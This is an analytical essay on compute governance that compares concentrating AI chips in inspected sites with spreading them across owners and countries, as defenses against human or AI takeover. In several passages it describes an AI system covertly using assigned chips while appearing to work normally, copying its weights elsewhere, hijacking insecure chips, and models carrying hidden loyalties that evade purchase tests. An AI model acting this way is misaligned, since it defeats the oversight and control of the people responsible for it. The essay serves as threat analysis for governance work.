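# Distributed versus concentrated control of AI compute as a defense against takeover

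## AI compute, who controls it, and two kinds of takeover

AI compute is the stock of specialised data-center chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The most capable models need very large numbers of these chips, so whoever controls the chips also has some control over what people can do with advanced AI and what AI systems can do by themselves. People who fear that someone could use AI to seize power, or that AI systems could seize it themselves, disagree about who should control the chips. Some want them gathered in a few places where inspectors can watch them. Others want them spread over many owners and countries so that no one can command them all. A third proposal puts controls inside the chips and divides the keys to those controls among several parties.

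Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit the work because they perform many calculations in parallel, according to Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026). Developers use them for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers (its weights), and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Owners can switch most of these chips between the two.

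Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because chips take months to reach a data center and start work.

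### Why chips are a point of leverage

Software, data and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through chips because of four properties. Large stocks of chips are detectable, since they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that an owner can keep someone away from a chip far more easily than from an algorithm. Regulators can count them, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps of making them.

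The scale of the largest users supports the point about detection. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. But detection from outside is still incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July 2026 Epoch had mapped more than 60 very large data centers, some still under construction, with a combined capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The rest is in smaller sites or in places researchers have not yet mapped. A government with powers of inspection could presumably find more.

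Cost further limits who can control AI compute. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, his interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Few organisations can pay that, and those that can depend on very few suppliers. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, owns no factories. It relies on outside manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes 90% of the world's most advanced processors, according to The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026*. A finished AI chip also needs high-speed memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks both as scarce inputs. Chip manufacturers in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines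 print the finest circuits. The interview with Dylan Patel identifies ASML as the tightest constraint on growth by 2030.

Because AI chips are scarce, their manufacturer has real influence over who gets them. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC recently refused requests for more production from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps build Google's TPUs. This influence matters more because the stock of AI compute is growing so fast. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch's data. At that rate, more than three-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old, so whoever allocates new chips will have determined where most chips are within a year or two.

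Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controlling compute has limits. Some specialised systems with dangerous uses, including military ones, need little compute. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, so a compute threshold that catches every dangerous project today may miss some later.

### Two kinds of takeover

In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to illegitimately seize lasting, largely unchecked power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize such power against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Both need compute, for somewhat different reasons.

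People trying to seize power need compute mainly to run AI workers. Earlier usurpers depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that could do those people's work would weaken that check, but every copy of a model occupies chips while it runs, so replacing many people takes many chips. The group may also want compute to train a model that is loyal to it alone, or to keep its own models ahead of everyone else's. Depriving opponents of chips would help it stay ahead as well as acquiring more would.

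Someone inside a company the size of OpenAI who could redirect its chips would have a very large AI workforce without buying any hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. According to the same analysis, a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

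An AI system depends on compute more directly, since a model does nothing unless chips are running it. With more chips, it can run more copies, work faster and train a successor. A system attempting takeover could start with the chips its developer had already assigned to it, doing unauthorised work while appearing to do its assigned tasks. It could also copy its weights to machines elsewhere, but it would have to rent those machines, use them without permission, or get access through human helpers. It has no legal title to anything and holds no office, so at first it needs working access to chips.

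That difference shapes the dispute between the two schools. A head of state or chief executive may command chips lawfully until the moment they seize power, and a monitor who answers to them offers no protection. An AI system's use of chips for a takeover is unauthorised from the start, so a monitor who notices it can act. The two dangers also overlap, because if a small group gathers a huge fleet of AI systems for its own ends and they turn out not to obey, the systems could take over themselves. Nobody knows how much compute either kind of takeover would require.

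### Five meanings of "control"

"Control of compute" can mean owning chips, hosting them under one's law, using them, making them, or having the technical power to permit or stop their use. A party that has one of these kinds of control often lacks the others. For example, when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, the Chinese company uses the chips, but a cloud company owns them. Malaysia hosts them, so its courts and police can reach the building. TSMC made them to Nvidia's design, and the cloud company's engineers can stop the work by closing the customer's account. An arrangement that spreads one kind of control may leave another with very few parties. Compute is currently spread somewhat among owners, little among countries, and even less among manufacturers.

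Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five companies' share was already 63% in the first quarter of 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described control of compute as fairly widely distributed. Five competing owners are a good deal harder to command than one if they can act independently, but all five answer to the same government.

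The developers of the best-known models mostly stand outside that group of owners. OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very little of what they used. Epoch AI's median estimates, with their 90% confidence intervals, are these:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
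| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the stock if 16 million were then running. Much of the rest served smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI. Who uses compute can also change much faster than who owns it. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

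Use of AI compute may soon become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and that their fleets quadruple each year while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The projection assumes that the cloud and chip industries can keep supplying the two companies at that pace, which Epoch AI doubts.

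Ownership figures don't show where chips are located, because Epoch attributes a chip to the company that owns it, and American cloud companies often build abroad. A newer Epoch dataset, released in October 2026, uses customs records to track location. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker.

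On these figures, all other countries together host less than a fifth of the total, and much of that is probably foreign-owned. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* puts the share controlled by the United States and China at 90%, and cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs in which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

How much compute a country controls therefore depends heavily on what one counts, and China is the clearest case. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally made up just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median estimate of 660,000. Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries, which tallies of what China owns or hosts leave out. ChinaTalk's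 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all of these sources in April 2026 and got about 2.8 million, well over twice the legally bought total. It warns that this figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that caps the amount of compute that firms may rent to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The rule does not cover compute inside the United States, so the renting might simply move from Johor to the suburbs of Washington. The United States would then host the chips, and American companies might own them, but Chinese firms would still be using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes more generally that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely.

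Hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself give a government control of the company, according to Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), which compared 47 countries and territories. The report links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which involves work done in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts work in four positions, but Vietnamese firms hold just one. A state that wants to direct how chips on its territory are used still needs laws that apply to the operator and officials who can enforce them.

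Manufacturing is the most concentrated stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI compute, according to the methodology for Epoch AI's ownership data, and by mid-2026 its Blackwell family alone made up half of total peak capacity. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Within China, Nvidia had 34% of the market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But competition among designers does little to make manufacturing less concentrated, because Nvidia and Google compete for the same production lines at TSMC, and almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

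These numbers are imperfect. Epoch AI's ownership data ends with 2025 and covers chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Epoch counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before they run. A large minority of the chips fall into an "Other" group of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and laboratories that Epoch cannot break down, and some chips listed under one company have several owners. The main figures leave out smuggled chips, but including the median estimate of 660,000 would lower the American companies' 71% share by only about two percentage points.

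The unit itself is a more serious worry, because an H100-equivalent ignores memory and the speed of links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Blackwell chips make up 73% of the world's capacity on Epoch's newer index for that kind of work, compared with 50% on the older measure. Owners of the latest chips may therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run AI agents than the ownership figures suggest.

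The power to permit or stop chips is the hardest of the five to measure. A data center's operator has it over the machines it runs. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to extend it, including remote enforcement through the hardware and a scheme in which several parties must agree before a risky training run. Such chip-level controls could let a party halt chips that it did not own, host or use, and whoever held a single set of keys could do so across every owner and country in the figures above.

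### Signatures and attestation

Proposals of this kind rest on two tools from cryptography. A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message and whether it has changed since. The signer first generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer runs a calculation that combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone can then verify the signature with a second calculation that uses the message, the signature and the public key. This check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Forging a signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computation, as long as the mathematics behind the scheme holds. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so the check also passes if the signer was a thief or an official acting under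 threat.

An attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and what software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. A remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it along with the fingerprint, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new. The verifier then checks the manufacturer's certificate and the chip's signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. A match is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded that software. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws, what the chip's user intends, or where the chip is. It also depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret,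 since anyone who stole that key could certify counterfeit chips.

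## The argument for concentrating compute where it can be watched

Since attestation leaves a chip's location and its user's aims unknown, one proposal is to allow large numbers of chips only in places that inspectors can visit. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Some uses of compute could be catastrophic even if only one actor attempts them.
2. The more independent holders of compute there are, the likelier it is that one of them will make the attempt.
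3. Inspectors can watch, secure and shut down a few large sites more easily than many small ones.
4. People can trust whoever oversees those sites, or can restrain them.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone may think big data centers are easy to inspect but not want any government to run the inspections.

### One attempt could be enough

Societies tolerate many dangerous technologies because one person's misuse does limited damage and the police can deal with it afterwards. People who want compute concentrated think this won't hold for some uses of advanced AI. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make such a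 system share human aims, so anyone who built one, anywhere, would endanger everyone. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at top AI conferences how things would turn out if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey measures opinion, and most respondents gave lower odds, but Scher and colleagues point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

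Weapons designed with AI's help are another worry. A forum essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can pick one they have neglected. For example, releasing two engineered diseases at once would cost far less than preparing for several pandemics. The essay claims that the cost of defense grows exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while the cost of attack grows only linearly. It offers no data for those growth rates, so its examples make an imbalance plausible but don't show how large it would be.

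The main objection is that defenders will have AI too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, other people's AI can help design a vaccine, and the largest states will have far more compute than any terrorist. Scher and colleagues accept that defense may eventually win in some fields, such as computer security, but they expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet strengthened. A single bad gap of that kind would make the premise true. Such a gap seems likely enough to take seriously, although nobody has shown that AI can produce a weapon with no defense.

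A harder problem for this school is that concentrating compute helps only against catastrophes that take a lot of it to cause. If a few chips were enough to design a devastating weapon, inspectors at the largest data centers would never see the work.

### More holders, more chances

A disaster of this kind could happen without anyone wanting it. In 2016 three philosophers described how a group of well-meaning people can end up doing something that most of them think is a mistake. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but the harm happens if even one of them misjudges it and acts. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic person, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

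Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people were in a position to do it, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The paper also has a simple model of a harmful project that each agent has about a one in six chance of wrongly judging to be good. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is already about half.

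Each AI developer with enough chips to train a dangerous model decides for itself whether the model is safe, and the caution of the others doesn't protect anyone if one of them is wrong. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years. If fewer parties had enough chips to proceed, there would be fewer separate chances to get it wrong.

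The model should be applied cautiously because it assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same pool and face similar commercial pressure, so they will often be wrong together. An extra developer therefore adds less risk than the model implies, and removing one reduces risk by less. The model also leaves out anyone who could stop a project after someone else starts it, whereas real rivals might notice a dangerous project and resist it.

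Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies besides having fewer agents. People who could each act alone should discuss their evidence, defer to the group, or demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of their model, two agents should each go ahead only if the benefit they estimate is more than about half the size of a typical error. With four agents, it should be as large as a typical error. These remedies work only if everyone follows them, and an overconfident developer in a race is unlikely to, which is a fair argument for enforcing restraint by controlling chips.

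But the same paper also describes the opposite problem. When every member of a group must agree, one mistaken member can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. Overseers of compute would face this problem if each had a veto.

### Fewer sites are easier to watch

The best-developed argument for concentration is that large data centers are easier to find and inspect. Scher and colleagues think a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably also find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these estimates, but splitting compute across smaller sites leaves less for a satellite to see at each one and gives inspectors more buildings to check.

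Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would therefore require chips to be gathered in places where inspectors could work. Any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the host government had declared to an international technical body. Chips would count as one group if they shared a site, had fast links between them or worked together on a task. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. They would then have to update a register of the chips every 90 days and get the technical body's approval before moving any.

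Owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it is, with inspectors inside. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented machines.

The main restriction inside those buildings would be on training. The draft would cap the total number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run at 10²⁴ for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer was using only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the upper limit, to train its V3 model, which was already near the leading edge in August 2025.

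The limit on unmonitored clusters is consistent with these training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. So a person with a small private cluster could do modest work, but a banned run would be impractical.

That safety margin would shrink quickly if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as 10²⁴ produces today, and the private cluster could do the work in a week. The draft would therefore also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Monitoring buildings would soon not be enough, so governments would also have to monitor thousands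 of people, interviewing researchers and keeping track of where they work.

Inspectors could check how operators were using the chips by installing cameras, measuring power use and rerunning samples of declared work. The draft also allows for chip-level controls that would let the United States and China jointly disable chips whose use they could not verify. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Violations could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, even against countries that had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it left.

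The main weakness is chips that remain outside the declared sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If inspectors missed 10,000 H100s, a small fraction of what smugglers have taken into China, those chips would be enough for 625 clusters of the permitted size. Someone might also link those clusters, since developers have become better at training one model across many sites.

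The draft also treats training as the dangerous step and lets existing models keep running. That was easier to defend in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Inspectors would have to check not only whether anyone was training new models but also what existing models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

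Gathering the chips may also be only temporary. Scher and colleagues say it might not be necessary if chips could reliably report on their own use, and they adopt an earlier estimate that the technology would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they argue, inspectors need physical access, because owners could bypass remote monitoring or refuse to install the firmware it needs.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that relies much less on location. Chips would stay with their owners, and registries would record who had them and where. Governments would limit how many chips factories made and who could buy them. Each chip could also be licensed for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would shut down or slow severely until the operator obtained a new licence. The licensing would work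 even on machines with no internet connection. Manufacturers could introduce a basic version through firmware within about a year, but a well-funded operator might defeat it or forge a licence. Versions in tamper-resistant hardware would take longer.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a third design, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips and the organisations responsible for them would report to both a national and an international agency how much computation they had done. The international agency would agree limits with member governments and could lower those limits as algorithms improved.

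| Proposal | Where the chips would be | Main limits | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared, inspected sites | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations; restrictions on research | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | With their owners, recorded in registries | Operating licences; caps on computation, production and exports | National regulators or a treaty body |
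| *Keep the Future Human* | With the organisations responsible for them, which report their use | A legal limit on computation | An international agency and its member states |

The pause button would leave chips more spread out than MIRI's draft would, but the power to permit their use might be just as concentrated. Each of these designs needs an overseer that people can trust.

### The case for a single holder

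If one takeover attempt could succeed, and every extra holder adds another chance of an attempt, the safest number of holders might be one. Some people who worry about AI takeover accept that conclusion, at least for AI powerful enough to invent new weapons or build its own successors, but they are generally happy for weaker AI to spread.

The argument starts from the possibility that attack will be much easier than defense. If many people had AI that could invent cheap weapons of mass destruction, sooner or later one of them would use it. Threats of retaliation keep a few nuclear states in check, but they work less well as the number of armed parties grows and some of them stop caring about survival. The remaining option would be to watch every laboratory, factory and computer that might produce such a weapon. As equipment became cheaper and smaller, this surveillance would have to become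 more intrusive. Whoever ran it would end up with supreme power, which spreading power was meant to prevent.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* reaches a similar conclusion but expects two governments to be in control. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments take over their leading AI labs and use their advantage to stop everyone else from building rivals. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and other work, once the authorities had removed its dangerous abilities.

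An obvious objection to a single holder is that an unchallenged ruler might be cruel. Supporters reply that past rulers were cruel mostly because they feared rivals or wanted other people's labor and land. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no shortage of anything, so even slight goodwill would be enough to give everyone a comfortable life. Supporters accept a chance of perhaps 1% to 10% that the ruler would be truly terrible, and think a struggle among many armed parties would be worse.

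Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. They point to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, as evidence that a ruler's behavior depends on how much power the subjects have. Removing the need for people's labor may not help, since a ruler who doesn't need people also has less reason to keep them alive. A superintelligent adviser wouldn't necessarily improve the ruler's judgement either, because rulers tend to prefer advisers who agree with them, and this ruler could have an AI built that always agreed.

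In a reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a reader argues that ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight. The reader thinks small groups will never be able to defeat the strongest states but should keep the ability to hurt them. But anyone who could hurt a state with an engineered disease could also kill a great many other people, so firearms are a poor guide to weapons of that sort.

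The argument for surveillance is stronger than the claim that absolute power would make a ruler kinder. If there is no good defense against even one cheap and devastating technology, somebody will need the power to stop its spread. But that doesn't establish how much power they need, or that one person should have it. The claim about kinder rulers has very little support, because no ruler has ever had power that secure. Besides giving control to one holder or to everyone, governments could limit the most dangerous systems and let people use the rest, or put the one powerful system under an elected body. Many people who favor a single holder would rather slow down or not build such AI yet.

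### Trusting the overseer

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse their system, but they think the present course is more dangerous. A private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Their agreement would stop anyone from building it. It would also leave chips in private ownership and have the United States and China check compliance separately, so neither had to take the other's word.

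This is a reasonable answer to the fear that someone will build a superintelligence and rule with it. It offers much less protection against a takeover using existing AI, because the draft would leave today's models running in the monitored data centers, where a usurper could use them. *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a takeover, and some of them would be in charge of the overseers.

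The features that make a site easy to inspect also make it easy to seize. Under the draft, a register would list every large cluster's location and the type and number of its chips. Inspectors might be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered in this way are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A president who wanted to take over the country's AI could use the register to send soldiers to those sites. If the chips were spread across many unlisted places, the president's staff would have to find them and then get many more operators to cooperate.

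The argument therefore depends most heavily on the premise that the overseer can be trusted. If the rest of the plan fails and many clusters stay hidden, a corrupt overseer still has rivals with their own chips, but if the plan succeeds, nobody outside the system has enough compute to resist whoever controls it. Better inspection makes an AI takeover harder, but it may remove existing protection against a human plot if the overseer is part of that plot.

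The host government could take control of the compute most easily. In the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute, the government could use courts, emergency orders or the police rather than break in. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might first gather the chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

Chinese inspectors at an American site would probably notice a seizure and report it, but could not stop it. The draft lists sanctions, sabotage and military strikes as China's possible responses, but using force against a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The United States would face the same danger if it acted against a seizure in China.

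The draft also restrains its two chief overseers, the United States and China, less than everyone else. At first they would be the only members of the executive council, which must agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, but these are least useful in the case that matters here, where a government misuses a data center that everyone already knows about.

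Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Countries could put their most important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate the machines of a government that broke away. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or require new chips to get regular permission from several parties to keep running. Any of these safeguards could make stolen chips useless to a usurper, but they would also let foreign governments cripple a country's lawful computing and give a usurper or a hostile AI system new controls to capture.

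## The argument for spreading compute across owners and countries

People who want compute spread out worry most about whoever would guard it. If many companies and countries have their own chips, nobody has to trust a single guard, because anyone attempting a takeover would face opponents with powerful AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Taking over requires a decisive advantage over everyone else, and capable AI doesn't provide one if others have it too.
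2. People who have their own compute can use it to resist.
3. They would notice an attempt in time, and they would act.
4. Their AI systems would not all fail or turn against them together.

The argument is stronger against a human usurper than against an AI one, mainly because of the last premise.

### No monopoly on intelligence

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, made a political case for decentralisation in the essay *All Watched Over*. Barak thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. That includes the AI itself, since a model's good character is no substitute for democracy. Barak argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than because its presidents were consistently virtuous.

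Barak admits that the technology is moving toward concentration. In the 1970s, hobbyists who disliked IBM's huge mainframes helped create the personal computer. AI systems, by contrast, are getting bigger and more expensive, because more compute makes them more capable. Barak thinks people and legislators can still choose to spread the power these systems bring.

Barak also warns against chasing perfect safety. Governments have often cited threats to justify taking away people's freedoms, and some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it even in these cases.

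Those examples are an imperfect guide to AI takeover. Americans could look back on McCarthyism and change course because the spies never came close to taking away their power to do so, whereas an AI takeover might. Barak argues more persuasively that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. A government that gathered the chips in an emergency might never give them back. But checks and balances only work if someone is strong enough to enforce them, and Barak doesn't work out how much compute that would take.

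### How big an advantage a takeover needs

A group whose AI can design weapons or break into computers is unlikely to take over a country whose other institutions have equally good AI. The group could still do terrible harm without gaining power, so spreading compute could make it easier to cause a catastrophe even if it also makes a takeover harder.

A usurper may also need only a small, brief advantage. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. The plotters only had to keep the rest of the army from intervening, not defeat it. Compute held by others therefore helps prevent a takeover only if its owners are able and willing to use it before the outcome is decided.

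An AI system would start without any official authority, but it might gain an advantage quickly. Once AI systems do most AI research, a developer's lead of a few months could mean a huge gap in ability. Dividing chips equally wouldn't close that gap, because a developer with better algorithms gets more out of every chip.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to require the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as extra computation. The rule would limit how far ahead the leader could get, but it would leave competitors running models from a single source.

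### Three routes to a coup

How much other people's compute would help against a human usurper depends on the usurper's method. *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI that surpasses top human experts could make a coup easier.

The simplest route is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one of the analysis's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

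Spreading compute does little to prevent a coup by one person who commands the army's robots, because ten competing suppliers could all sell the army robots that obey that person. The remedy is to divide command so that no individual can direct enough machines for a coup. Orders might have to pass through several officers or be approved by several senior officials, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders.

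AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive whose researchers are mostly obedient AI systems could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could build it into their successors, including one that the army eventually buys. Tests at the time of purchase might miss the loyalty, because the models doing the company's work would already be helping to hide it.

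Independent developers help protect against a coup, since corrupting one supplier may not be enough if an army buys from several. Developers with equally good AI can also examine each other's models, which a much weaker auditor could not do well. The protection fails if the suppliers all use one developer's AI to design their products, since that developer could then corrupt everything the army buys.

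The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could invent weapons, plan a political campaign or break into military systems. A few people might get such access because only one developer could afford the newest models, or because a government had merged the developers. Inside a company, the chief executive could demand unrestricted use while employees got a limited version. If AI then replaced the employees, only the people at the top would still be using the best models.

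Sharing weakens this route most directly, because the danger comes from the gap between the plotters and everyone else. If a legislature's staff have AI as good as the president's, they can look for the legal loopholes the president plans to use. If network defenders get a hacking model first, they can fix flaws before a plotter exploits them. *AI-enabled coups* proposes different degrees of sharing for different abilities:

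| Ability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Political and general strategy | The public where possible; otherwise company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking and computer defense | At first, people securing critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that they can detect hidden loyalties |
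| Weapons development | Restricted use, overseen by several government bodies |

Spreading decision-making power would also help. A company could have a strong independent board, and its contracts with the government could let either side block a dangerous project. Countries could make decisions jointly too. The analysis cites the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against third parties without each other's consent.

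A legislature could use the best models through a cloud account without owning chips, but whoever ran the data center could close that account on the day of a coup. If the legislature owned chips and held a copy of the weights, it could keep using the models.

Even if compute is spread across many American owners, a president could seize their chips, so it matters whether other countries have their own. Foreign governments might not intervene in an American coup, but their compute could help them avoid falling under the new ruler's control. *AI-enabled coups* warns of a serious danger that a usurper in the leading AI country could go on to dominate the rest of the world.

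Spreading chips across many owners would be a less reliable defense against an AI takeover. The owners could use their chips to search for intrusions and repair software, but a hostile AI that is good at hacking could take over the chips and run more copies of itself on them. An owner with poor security may therefore strengthen the attacker more than the defenders.

### Noticing in time

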